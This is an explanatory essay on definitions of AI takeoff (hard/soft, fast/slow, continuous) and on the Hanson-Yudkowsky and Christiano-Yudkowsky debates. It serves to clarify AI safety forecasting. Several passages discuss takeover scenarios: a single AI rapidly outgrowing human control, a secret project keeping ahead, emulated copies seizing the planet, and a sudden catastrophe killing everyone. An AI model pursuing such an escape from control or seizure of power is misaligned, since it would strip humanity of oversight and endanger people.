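# Hard and Soft AI Takeoff: Which Disagreements Were About Definitions

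## What "takeoff" has meant, and how to test whether a dispute is about words

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or in which its effects transform the world. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI have argued since at least 2008 about what this period will be like. The answer affects how long governments would have to respond, whether one company or state could gain power over all the others, and whether engineers could test safety methods on weaker systems before relying on them for stronger ones. Takeoff is separate from timelines, which are about how many years remain until some AI milestone, so a person can expect human-level AI in 2060 and a takeoff that lasts a week.

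Takeoffs are usually labeled hard or soft, fast or slow, and continuous or discontinuous. The people who coined or refined these terms were measuring different things, and most of the later disputes stem from five of their definitions. Many writers nonetheless treat the three pairs as interchangeable. For example, the December 2024 version of *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, equates soft with slow and hard with fast, and describes a soft takeoff as one in which an AI improves itself over years or decades.

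### Five definitions

The usual meaning of "hard takeoff" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of AI. He imagined a single system that quickly becomes more capable than the rest of the world can control. The main cause, in his *Hard Takeoff* (2008), is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI rewrites its own methods of thinking and the improved version is better at the next rewriting. He compared this to an investor who uses the interest from bonds to buy more bonds, so that the total grows exponentially (dy/dt = my), whereas the total interest collected by an investor who spends it grows linearly (y = mt). Yudkowsky expected a chain of such loops inside an AI either to peter out, because each improvement yields too little for the next, or to "go FOOM", a phrase that gave his position its nickname. A soft takeoff would require returns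 to diminish at exactly the right rate, and he thought an AI was unlikely to hit this "soft takeoff keyhole". He also thought a slowly improving AI might leap ahead if it suddenly got thousands of times more computing power, or if it crossed a threshold like the one that perhaps separates humans from chimpanzees.

In this vocabulary, soft takeoff just means that hard takeoff doesn't happen. Yudkowsky declined to put a number on the speed. One reader of the post objected that the constant m can take any value, so the equation doesn't separate fast takeoff from slow. The reader was right, because with m at 0.03 a year, the same equation describes an ordinary economy that doubles every 23 years. The keyhole argument therefore has to rest on Yudkowsky's beliefs about self-improving minds in particular. Another reader took "hard takeoff" to mean a takeoff without warning, which is a different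 meaning again.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom dropped most of this vocabulary in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and classified takeoffs by duration. He measured the time from a machine of roughly human level to strong superintelligence, an intellect vastly greater than that of all present-day humanity combined. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, reports that he called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. The classes matter because institutions would have time to adapt during a takeoff that lasts decades but not during one that lasts hours.

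In Bostrom's model, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the optimization power applied to it (the effort and skill going into improving it) divided by its recalcitrance (how strongly it resists improvement). He expected the effort to jump once AI reached human level and attracted investment, and again at what he called crossover, after which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. Since he also thought recalcitrance would probably fall or hold steady, he concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one. The guide's own commentary is skeptical because effort on many projects rises all the time, and none of them has grown to rival the rest of the world in producing what it needs for its own progress.

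*Redefining Fast Takeoff*, a 2019 post that grew out of a summer program on AI safety, also objects to measuring takeoff in calendar time. It considers a case in which human-level AI arrives as faithful simulations of people who share humanity's aims. The step to superintelligence might then take a few days and still be fully under control, because the simulated people would get so much work done in that time. The post proposes measuring takeoff by the amount of useful safety work that humanity can do between human-level AI and superintelligence. For instance, if AI tools made every computer scientist a hundred times as effective, they could do 150 years of work at the old pace in eighteen months. But the post offers only rough proxies for this measure, such as the number of safety papers published in the interval, and a commenter pointed out that nobody knows how much work the problem needs.

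Continuity is a third quantity. The researcher Katja Grace and her group AI Impacts asked whether the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence), AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, would break with past trends. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above its past trend. Its size is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. Computer chess ratings, for example, jumped in 2007 by a bit over five years' worth of progress. Jumps of more than about ten years seemed to be rare in any technology, and the group found no convincing argument that AGI would be an exception. Matthew Barnett, who also writes on AI forecasting, later defined the opposite case, a continuous takeoff, as one in which AI stays roughly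 on the path that past progress would have led people to expect.

A takeoff can be continuous in this sense and still be very fast. AI Impacts noted that a feedback loop in which AI improves AI "would not strictly be a discontinuity", since each step would be only a little faster than the last, though a quick enough loop would look much like one from the outside. By that reasoning, Yudkowsky's FOOM could be continuous. Whether a change counts as a discontinuity also depends on which trend one extrapolates. Someone who extrapolated the technical progress of the 1700s would have missed the Industrial Revolution, and would have had to call it a discontinuity even if each year in it followed smoothly from the year before. People also applied the word to different things. In a reply that *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* reproduces, Grace explained that she meant one system doing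 much better than the system before it. A sudden jump partway through training mattered to her only if the finished system was far better than its predecessors.

The fourth definition is economic. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected people to build slightly worse versions of AGI before AGI itself, and expected those versions to already transform the world. To make this checkable, *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) defined "slow" in terms of world output, the total value of what the world's economies produce in a year. Takeoff is slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise.

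A doubling in four years means average growth of about 19% a year, since 1.19 to the fourth power is about 2. A doubling in one year means 100% growth. At 3% a year, a fairly normal rate for the world economy, output takes about 23 years to double. Growth could also accelerate over the four years, for example with successive annual rates of 5%, 12%, 22% and 40%. The word "complete" matters in the definition because it requires the four years to come first. Without that requirement, nearly every takeoff would count as slow, because output at least doubles over almost any four-year stretch that ends with a one-year doubling.

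Christiano's test measures economic output, which can grow at a different pace from AI capability. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves gradually but makes up a small part of the economy until just before it becomes transformative. Total output then barely changes until it rises sharply at the end, so gradual progress in AI counts as a fast takeoff by the doubling criterion.

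The criterion also allows for a world in which output never doubles within a year. Barnett called the economic version of this view "no takeoff", meaning that growth does not rise to a very high level, perhaps 30% a year, even after people have developed advanced AI. He named the philosopher William MacAskill as a notable skeptic of takeoff. One argument for skepticism is that world growth has slowed since the 1960s despite personal computers and the internet. The view allows for the possibility of superintelligent machines but holds that they would not set off an economic explosion. An economy that settled at 40% growth a year would fall between the two thresholds. It would double about every two years and be unlike anything in history, but it would never double within one year.

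### Two worlds with the same eighteen months

In a hypothetical world A, output doubles over four years and then doubles again in the fifth. Several firms stay level with one another throughout. Human-level AI appears midway through the fourth year and becomes superintelligent eighteen months later.

In world B, too, the step from human-level AI to superintelligence takes eighteen months. But the systems stay inside a few laboratories for nearly all of that time, and the economy keeps growing at 3% a year. In the last few weeks, one project's system improves so quickly that no rival or government can restrain it. Over the next year, the factories it designs double world output.

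| Definition | What it measures | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard or soft | Whether one system rapidly outgrows the world's ability to control it | Soft | Hard |
| Clock time | Time from human-level AI to strong superintelligence | Moderate | Moderate |
| Continuity, applied to output | Years of earlier growth packed into the one-year doubling | About 4 | About 23 |
| Doubling criterion | Whether a four-year doubling comes before a one-year doubling | Slow | Fast |
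| No takeoff | Whether growth stays below a very high level | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Bostrom's clock does not distinguish these worlds. Christiano's criterion does, because four years at 3% raise output by less than 13%, far short of a doubling. Yudkowsky's distinction does too, because nobody pulls ahead in world A. The figures for continuity depend on which baseline is used. They compare each one-year doubling with the pace of the four years before it. Comparing world A's fifth year with the decades of 3% growth before the boom would give 23 there too. AI Impacts leaves the choice of baseline to judgment.

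Yudkowsky and Christiano sort these two worlds the same way only because of how the example combines their features. Suppose instead that all the leading firms made the final leap together after years of 3% growth. That takeoff would be soft, since no single system outgrew the others, but fast by the doubling criterion. If world A's boom ran its full course and one project then broke away, the takeoff would be hard, but slow by the doubling criterion.

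World B is close to the future Yudkowsky (2021) described, in which growth of about 5% a year is followed by sudden catastrophe. If the catastrophe kills everyone, output never doubles in a year, so a literal reading of the doubling criterion would group this future with one in which AI is an economic disappointment. Christiano plainly did not intend the criterion to group them together.

### Attempts to sort out the vocabulary

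By 2020 the confusion was bad enough that Barnett compiled a catalogue of about a dozen definitions. He complained that people would argue for a "slow" or "fast" takeoff and then, when he asked them precisely what they meant, describe something quite different from what he had expected. Besides the five senses above, his list included Tobias Baumann's proposal to track how quickly autonomous AI systems gain a larger share of the world's economic activity. Baumann wanted to avoid milestones such as "human-level" because AI will probably pass people in some skills long before others. Barnett also warned against assuming that the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's best-known opponent, expected slow change. Hanson denied that one project would pull far ahead, but he thought the economy's doubling time might fall to months.

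A catalogue tells readers which meanings are in circulation. It does not show them which ones a given pair of people disagree about. In 2021 a group of researchers took a different approach and split "will takeoff be fast or slow?" into four questions:

- Will a feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, drive capabilities to an extremely high level extremely quickly?
- Will capabilities jump around the arrival of human-level AI even without such a loop, for example because a great deal of unused computing power is waiting for the right program?
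- How fast will the world economy grow once human-level AI is a mature technology?
- Will many systems have comparable power, or only a few?

The group drew a diagram of how the answer to one of the four questions affects the others. A strong feedback loop, for instance, makes it easier for one project to get far ahead of the others. Still, people can answer the questions separately, and two opponents may agree on three of them. The list does not include Bostrom's interval. Worlds A and B differ on the fourth question, and may differ on the first two, even though that interval is eighteen months in both.

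### Banning the word

Philosophers have a general procedure for disputes that may be about words. In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some expression means. His opening example comes from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. Bystanders agree about where the man and the squirrel were, but argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left.

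It is often hard to get people to define their terms, so Chalmers recommends a test that doesn't require definitions. The parties stop using the contested word and look for a sentence they still disagree about, whose truth is part of what they were arguing about. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about the world; otherwise it was probably verbal. For example, it is hard to state any disagreement about Pluto in the argument over whether it is a planet without using the word "planet". If the new sentence contains another suspicious word, the parties ban that word too and repeat the test. They will often have to do this in disputes about takeoff, because "human-level" and "superintelligent" are nearly as unclear as "fast".

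*Taboo Your Words* (Yudkowsky, 2008) recommended much the same method ten months before *Hard Takeoff*. The method is based on a party game in which players must describe a thing without naming it. In the essay's example, Albert says that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says that it doesn't. When they can't use the word "sound", Albert says that the air vibrates and Barry says that nobody hears anything, and both can be right.

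The two versions differ in whether they allow replacement terms. Chalmers allows what he calls the subscript gambit, which gives each side's meaning a new label, such as takeoff-1 for Bostrom's interval and takeoff-2 for Christiano's doublings. *Taboo Your Words* warns against inventing any replacement and asks for a description of what one would observe. The gambit is convenient when definitions are as precise as Christiano's. The stricter rule is safer for definitions like "one system rapidly outgrows the rest of the world", because a subscript can make a vague idea look precise. A variant meant for takeoff appears in *takes on takeoff*, which reports an unsuccessful attempt to pin down what other people's views on fast and slow implied. It suggests listing everything one cares about in the question, such as whether it will be safe to have one AI system supervise a slightly smarter one.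 With a full list, disagreements over the word "discontinuity" would no longer matter.

Chalmers acknowledges that the method is a rule of thumb and that its result applies only to the particular people in a dispute. Two people may disagree over a sentence only because they use a word differently, while another two who disagree over the same sentence have a factual dispute. So it makes no sense to ask whether "the takeoff debate" as a whole is verbal. A verbal dispute can also matter in practice when a word has strong associations, as "torture" does in politics. "Slow" may be such a word. An official who hears that takeoff will be slow could easily conclude that there is no hurry, even if the speaker meant that the economy would double in four years.

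When two people run the test on takeoff, they may find that they disagree only about words. One calls world A slow and the other, following Bostrom, calls it moderate, but once they drop both words they expect exactly the same events. More often the dispute narrows. A believer in slow takeoff and a believer in fast takeoff might agree about the eighteen months and about rough parity among the firms, and differ only over whether weaker AI will have doubled world output beforehand. Other disputes remain intact. Someone who expects world A and someone who expects world B can give up every contested term and still disagree about the economy and about who ends up in control.

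The test can also reveal hidden disagreement. Yudkowsky wrote that if you ask a group of futurists whether artificial intelligence will arrive within thirty years, at least half will say yes and congratulate one another on their consensus, but if they can't use the term, they may turn out to expect quite different things. Two forecasters who both predict a "moderate takeoff" could also disagree. One may expect years of visible upheaval with several firms about equally advanced, while the other expects an ordinary economy until a few weeks before the end.

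## Hanson and Yudkowsky: one dominant project or many, heard as fast or slow

Hanson and Yudkowsky had the best-known argument about takeoff in posts from June to December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and the transcript of a live debate from 2011. People often remember the exchange as slow takeoff against fast takeoff, the misreading of Hanson that Barnett warned against.

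Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, and that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented. In *Setting the Stage*, Hanson wrote that their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put that chance below 1% and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

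### One system or many

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that makes tools useful for improving its other tools. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would improve one another. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools never seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

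Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop left out the most important part, which was improving the brain that does the inventing. People have invented writing and science, but their brains have stayed much the same. Recursive self-improvement would change the inventor as well, and Yudkowsky expected it to happen inside one system.

Hanson thought the first machine intelligences would probably be whole-brain emulations, or "ems", which are software copies of particular people made by scanning a brain and simulating it on a computer. *Emulations Go Foom* describes how a race to build them might go. Once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try. There are probably not many ways to emulate a brain, so Hanson found it hard to see how the winner could be much more than a year ahead. The winner would then have to make its emulation cheaper, mostly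 through many small savings. When an em cost much less than the wages of some profession, the revenue would tempt some project to start selling, even at the risk of leaking its secrets. Different groups might be the first to emulate a brain, to sell ems, and to reach very low costs. At the extreme, Hanson imagined a leading country dominating the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution.

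### Why output would double within months

An economy that adds machines without adding workers gets less and less out of each new machine. Ems would remove this limit because the workers would be machines too. Doubling the factories and the workforce together roughly doubles output, and the extra output can pay for more of both. On the Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, Hanson said that factories could make ems as fast as anyone liked, that wages would fall to near subsistence, and that the economy could double roughly every month. It now doubles about every fifteen years. His 1998 equations for such an economy had already given a doubling time on the order of months.

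Hanson also argued from history, in a passage Yudkowsky quotes in *The Weak Inside View*. He saw the past as long periods of steady growth, each ending when a much faster mode of growth appeared. The new modes began with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He thought the last three jumps in the growth rate were similar in size. The earlier transitions suggested that the next would take a few years at most and leave the economy doubling every week to every month, about 180 to 780 times as fast as today. He held this view tentatively, giving a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before.

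Yudkowsky objected that Hanson was extending a trend past the point where its causes change. Human brains running at human speed produced all the recent growth in the series. If the next big invention were a set of drugs that each added five IQ points, Yudkowsky could believe in a doubling time of about seven years. If it were an AI redesigning itself, he saw no reason for growth to be as slow as one doubling a month. Hanson answered that his concepts came from a literature on economic growth that thousands of researchers had tested, and that Yudkowsky had made up his own. So they disagreed about speed, but even Hanson's figure was far faster than any growth in economic history.

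### How Hanson became the slow side

Later summaries tend to leave that figure out. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Scott Alexander describes Hanson as expecting "a gradual affair, like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolutions", with inventions building on one another over decades or centuries, and Yudkowsky as expecting a "lightning-fast" change. A post on the economics site Econlib sided with Hanson and predicted that any superintelligence would come "in a gradual and decentralized manner".

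"Decentralized" is a fair description of Hanson's view. "Gradual" fits the many small inventions he expected. He also thought ems were about two to six decades away, though that is a claim about timelines. But Alexander's comparison reverses Hanson's use of those revolutions, which Hanson picked because growth had jumped. In *Foom Debate, Again*, he lists humans, farming and industry as the last three cases of a big, sudden and lasting increase in the growth of the world's overall capacity.

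Yudkowsky's definition probably added to the confusion. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him as predicting a "fast, local increase in capability", where fast means weeks or hours. Hanson mostly rejected the "local" part, but many people thought he was rejecting "fast". In *The Age of Em*, he doubts a "local" explosion that starts with one AI system and a small team whose resources are tiny on a global scale. Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces the passage in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. Hanson's view also counts as a soft takeoff in Yudkowsky's vocabulary, so anyone who uses "soft" and "slow" interchangeably will call it slow. Yudkowsky did not make that mistake in 2008. His *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* describes Hanson's scenario as a "collective FOOM", with compound growth like today's but a much shorter doubling time.

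Under Christiano's doubling criterion, Hanson's scenario oddly counts as fast or slow depending on how long the acceleration takes. If growth accelerates smoothly from fifteen-year doublings to monthly ones over two or three years, in line with Hanson's 2008 estimate, output doubles within a single year before it has doubled over any complete four-year interval, so the takeoff is fast. If the same acceleration takes ten years, the takeoff is slow. Hanson later moved toward the longer figure. A recap quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* describes the economy entering a transition of roughly a decade sometime in the next few centuries, and perhaps doubling every few months or faster afterwards.

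### What is left without "fast" and "slow"

The live debate, held at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011, came close to applying Chalmers's test. According to *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, the motion was that first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against. They would still disagree if "quickly" were removed, because the motion is about how much of the world first movers would control. Hanson counted the debate as a win but gave this little weight, since contrarians usually "win" such debates.

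Speed does bear on those shares. In *Stuck In Throat*, Hanson said the hardest thing to believe was that an AI's abilities might double in an hour, because an hour is so much shorter than the lead one team has over another, or the time others need to react. Yudkowsky replied in *What I Think, If Not Why* that his argument didn't need such speeds and would still hold if the process took two years. An economy that doubled every month would double 24 times in that time. The argument then turned to secrecy. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it, and Yudkowsky said that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but hardly unheard of.

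Fast growth could even count against Hanson. If a project doubled its abilities every month and shared nothing, a one-year head start would make it about 4,000 times as capable as an identical project behind it. Hanson's year-long lead is harmless only if gains spread between projects through sales, leaks, imitation or shared standards. So his forecast depends much more on how well improvements spread than on how fast they come.

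How well they spread depends partly on what intelligence is made of. Yudkowsky thought it was mostly architecture, and that architecture was mostly deep insights. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, yet people can build things far beyond any ape. He inferred that evolution had not run into diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence, and he saw enough obvious flaws in human thinking to expect easy gains beyond it. Hanson replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car. He compared minds to cities, which work well because people have got many details right, so no theorist could suddenly design one vastly better than the rest.

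They also drew opposite lessons from the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. Yudkowsky thought Lenat's 1980s program Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. Lenat had decided that architecture was overrated and that AIs learned slowly because they knew so little, so he started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. Hanson found this reasonable, but Yudkowsky thought almost everything in Cyc was fake knowledge.

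If a mind needs a lot of content, it matters whether AI projects can trade that content. Yudkowsky observed that people writing AI programs in 2008 almost never plugged in what another program had learned. He argued that even if two AIs had the same code, neither could read the concepts the other formed on seeing its first apple. An AI would therefore find it much easier to improve its own code than to sell the improvement to another AI. Hanson answered in *Shared AI Wins* that new technologies usually start out in a wide variety of styles and then settle on common standards, and that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share. He thought humans had gained their huge lead over chimpanzees because chimpanzees could not copy human innovations, while farmers and industrialists could copy one another and had much smaller leads.

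Even in Hanson's preferred scenario, one group might win everything. Carl Shulman, who contributed to the debate, imagined a government that scans a few loyal experts and runs enormous numbers of copies at high speed. The copies improve the emulation technology, guard the state against rebellion and eventually take control of the rest of the planet. Hanson doubted that copies would stay so united, since twins fight and ideologues split into factions. He also expected companies to choose people to copy based on their sanity and earning power, which would rarely produce fanatical loyalty. Shulman thought no president who understood the stakes would leave such a company in private hands.

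Yudkowsky also argued that people would be in danger even if AIs shared their improvements with each other. Nobody could install those improvements in a biological brain, so humanity would be like a country that no one can invest in. Hanson thought ems would leave humans alone because exterminating humans would threaten the institutions, such as property rights, that kept the peace among ems. So agreeing about locality would not have settled how dangerous the future was.

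### Who was right, according to each of them

Yudkowsky has since said that events supported his view more than Hanson's, and went even further in his direction than he had argued. He meant that during the 2010s deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, scaled up and generalized much faster and earlier than his account in the debate suggested. This is mainly evidence about how far general learning methods can go. It does count against Hanson, who in 2008 called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence.

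But Hanson had also said that AI developers would need a way to inherit large parts of what humanity has learned. Language models do this by training on an enormous amount of human writing, so the same systems support one point from each man. Neither foresaw the route AI would take very well. Hanson had expected emulations, and when asked whether he was using neural networks in his own AI work, Yudkowsky answered "emphatically not".

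Hanson's later posts are about a different claim. In *Foom Debate, Again*, he grants that AIs able to redesign their own minds would be something new. But he doubts that this would be enough to cause another jump in growth, because dozens of factors have affected growth over the last few million years and it has jumped only three times. In 2014, responding to Bostrom's book, he asked how one small project could out-innovate the rest of the world combined, when better software also helps everyone else write better software. AI Impacts recorded that his view of intelligence might change if he saw examples of big, lumpy innovations that made a large difference to a system's performance, and in particular evidence of important architectural differences between the brains of humans and other primates.

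Yudkowsky was judging how much a few general methods can achieve, while Hanson was judging whether one project could use such a method to get far ahead of everyone else. Deep learning may well be a lumpy innovation of the kind Hanson asked about, but many competing laboratories use it. If a few simple methods led to general intelligence and a dozen firms had them at about the same time, Yudkowsky would be right about the methods and Hanson about who controls the result.

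## How a "slow" takeoff can mean more change, sooner

Christiano called his own forecast slow, whereas other people applied the word to Hanson's. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano warned readers against the word's usual associations. Under the heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress", he wrote that the two camps mostly agree about what happens once superintelligent AI exists, but disagree about the period before it. He argued that a slow takeoff would give AI "a larger impact on the world, sooner" during that period.

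The claim rests on his expectation that slightly worse AI would come first and have nearly as much effect on economic growth and military power. Part of his argument was about investors. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth spending half as much on an AI that could merely transform the world, because investors would have had six months of enormous profits. In a fast takeoff, as he described it, weaker systems matter little compared with the more capable AI that follows, and growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period at 30%.

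Christiano expected ordinary institutions to be struggling with AI well before anyone built a superintelligence. One reader of the 2018 essay admitted to having vaguely assumed, on hearing "slow takeoff", that those institutions would cope.

### Two worlds that explode in the same year

In a gradual takeoff, output might double over eight years, then over four, then two, then one. Growth would average about 9% a year during the first doubling, 19% during the second, 41% during the third and 100% during the last. After fifteen years, output would be 16 times what it was. This takeoff would be slow by the doubling criterion, because the four-year doubling ends at year 12, before the one-year doubling begins at year 14.

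In an abrupt world, output grows by 3% a year for the same fifteen years, reaching about 1.56 times its starting level. Then a superintelligent AI arrives and growth jumps to 3,000% a year, so output multiplies by 31 each year.

| Year | Gradual world | Abrupt world | Gradual divided by abrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 1.27 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 4 | 1.43 | 2.8 |
| 14 | 8 | 1.51 | 5.3 |
| 15 | 16 | 1.56 | 10.3 |

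The "slow" world is ahead throughout. By year 12 its economy has quadrupled, while people in the abrupt world have seen nothing that would have seemed unusual to their grandparents. Even after the explosion, the abrupt world takes another eight months to reach 16 times its starting output.

Year 15 is a natural place to put superintelligence in the gradual world too. If doubling times kept halving, the next doublings would take six months, three months, six weeks and so on. All of them together would take one year, so output would become infinite at year 16. This is hyperbolic growth, and Christiano expected something like it. Real growth would hit some limit first, but the steepest part of the curve would still come at about the same time as the explosion in the abrupt world.

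### Moving the explosion to year 5

The table depends on the assumption that both explosions happen in the same year. Yudkowsky objected to this in the written commentary that opens Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), and called Christiano's phrasing "disingenuous". He wrote that the date at which superintelligence comes within reach "is not a fixed point in time", because it depends on what one believes about how intelligence scales. People who believe in slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come later, counting from today.

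If the abrupt world's explosion came at year 5 instead, and the gradual world stayed the same, Christiano's claim would hold for the first five years but fail for the next decade. At year 5, output would be 1.54 times its starting level in the gradual world and 1.16 times in the abrupt one. The abrupt world would catch up about a month later and reach 16 times its starting output before the end of the sixth year, nine years before the gradual world.

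Even those five years make the claim look stronger than it is, because the example's gradual world speeds up from the first day. In the graph that Yudkowsky thought correct, the slow curve begins to rise only a little before the fast one peaks. If the gradual world also grows at 3% for four years before starting its eight-year doubling, then at year 5 it has 1.23 times its starting output and the fast world has 1.16 times. Economists might attribute that gap to one very good year. The gradual world then doesn't reach 16 times its starting output until nearly year 19.

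Yudkowsky also thought that Christiano had misdescribed the other side. Growth never reaches 3,000% a year in the sudden catastrophe that Yudkowsky expected.

Chalmers's test works well on "sooner". Christiano's sentence could mean that AI has larger effects in the years leading up to superintelligence, or that it has larger effects a given number of years from now. The first reading follows almost directly from what Christiano meant by slow takeoff, and Yudkowsky granted that slow-takeoff views may imply it. The second requires a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive, and the two men did differ on that. "Disingenuous" seems harsh, since Christiano had just said that he was comparing what happens before superintelligence. But the phrase "faster progress" in his heading does suggest the second reading.

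Christiano's dates were later because his forecast required several intermediate stages, and those stages take time. In the conversation after the commentary, Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's predictions would change if all hell broke loose in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano replied that if this meant a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that captures the Sun's energy, his prediction would have been wrong, but that a 2025 in which things merely felt crazy was a different case.

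The paradox shows that if two people agree on the year superintelligence will arrive, the one who expects a slow takeoff should expect more upheaval before then. If growth is still 3%, someone sure of the gradual world above can infer that the first doubling hasn't begun and that the explosion is at least fifteen years away. Someone who expects the abrupt world can infer nothing from that about the date, which might be next month. But despite its wording, the paradox gives no reason to think that a slow takeoff would bring any particular level of AI sooner.

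### Whether early AI would shorten the wait

Scott Alexander made the stronger claim in a 2023 review of researcher Tom Davidson's economic model of takeoff. He wrote that a slow takeoff would in some sense necessarily be faster than a fast one, because the slow curve is higher at every point when the two graphs are overlaid. That is true of curves that end together, like the columns in the table, but "necessarily" is too strong because the curves may end at different times.

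Raemon, a regular writer on LessWrong, made a better argument for the stronger claim in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024), based on causes rather than the shapes of curves. In a smooth takeoff, the AI at each stage helps to produce the next. In a sharp one, nobody seriously applies AI to AI development until near the end, so researchers work without its help for most of the process. Raemon therefore "weakly" expected smooth takeoffs to arrive earlier on average, counting from today.

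Suppose superintelligence requires twenty years of research at the present pace. In the sharp case, it takes twenty years. In the smooth case, researchers might work at the present pace for eight years, at double that pace for four years with the help of early AI tools, and at four times the present pace for one more year. They would finish the same research in thirteen years.

This is a real reason for a smooth takeoff to come sooner, but it relies on an assumption of the same kind as the one Yudkowsky attacked. The example assumes that both worlds need the same amount of research. People who expect a sharp takeoff often do so because they think one or two insights would be enough. If they are right, the sharp route might need only ten years of research and arrive three years before the smooth one, even without help from AI. Raemon's mechanism shows that useful early AI shortens a given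 path, but not which path is shorter.

The link between timelines and takeoff speed also matters for policy. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, divided possible futures into four categories by whether timelines were short or long and takeoff was slow or fast. He wrote that many at the company considered short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023) is an attempt by two writers outside OpenAI to reconstruct the reasoning. They did not fully accept it, and granted that a slow takeoff after a long wait would be better still, if it were possible.

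But they thought that a long wait could make a slow takeoff less likely. Computing power would accumulate in the meantime, and this surplus, known as a compute overhang, could let a new method go from a small trial to an enormous one almost at once. More laboratories, possibly less cautious ones, would also enter the field, and agreements to slow down would become harder to reach. They also argued that a month during takeoff is more useful than a month before it, because safety researchers can experiment on powerful systems and legislators can respond to something they can see. It might therefore make sense to give up some time before takeoff to have more time during it.

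One commenter pointed out that the post's diagram left out the effect that Raemon later described. Tools such as GPT-4 already speed up AI research. If companies held back all such tools until they could build a superintelligence, the world would have more time overall, so a slow takeoff shortens the time before it. The commenter guessed that a slow takeoff gives up about six months now to gain three later. That trade is worthwhile only if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months before it. Another commenter guessed that it was worth ten times as much for alignment research, which would easily meet that condition.

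Another objection was that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, since its speed depends mostly on the technology. A company can only choose whether to hurry. One commenter accepted this but still defended hurrying, using made-up odds of human survival in two equally likely scenarios. If takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, hurrying lowers the odds from 1% to zero. If overhangs matter a great deal and alignment is merely tricky, hurrying raises them from 5% to 50%. The average is then 25% with hurrying and 3% without. Nearly all of that advantage comes from the assumed jump to 50%, so the argument depends on how strong the evidence is that overhangs are so dangerous. The same commenter said "company acceleration" would be a more accurate name for the policy, but a less appealing one.

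### What to call it instead

Raemon's main complaint was about the term "slow takeoff." Raemon had long taken it to mean a takeoff that would take more calendar time, which people now usually call long timelines. Christiano, who had popularized the term, happened to expect both long timelines and smooth progress, so his forecasts did little to distinguish the two. Raemon believed the term had "wasted a ton of time" on LessWrong and would mislead policymakers who were just beginning to follow the subject. Raemon offered to bet that the confusion would have serious real-world consequences.

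The discussion under Christiano's 2018 essay contains a good example of the wasted arguments, though the post itself doesn't list any. One reader said that "slow takeoff" brought to mind science fiction in which human-level robots have been around for decades, and suggested "moderate" for a change that takes a few years. Another proposed naming the unit, as in "decades-measured" or "years-measured" takeoff. Christiano asked what exactly they would be measuring. If the economy doubles in 16 years, then in 8, 4 and 2, does that takeoff last decades or years?

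As replacements, Raemon suggested "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard". Raemon also found "continuous" and "discontinuous" acceptable, but doubted that people would keep using words with so many syllables. "Soft" and "hard" is the riskier of the two suggested pairs, because a sudden leap by a dozen firms together would be sharp but also soft in Yudkowsky's sense. Raemon put off writing the post for three years, unable to choose between the two pairs, and eventually ran a poll with nine options, including "gradual/abrupt" and "predictable/unpredictable". One commenter complained that anyone who wants to change a vocabulary should choose a word first.

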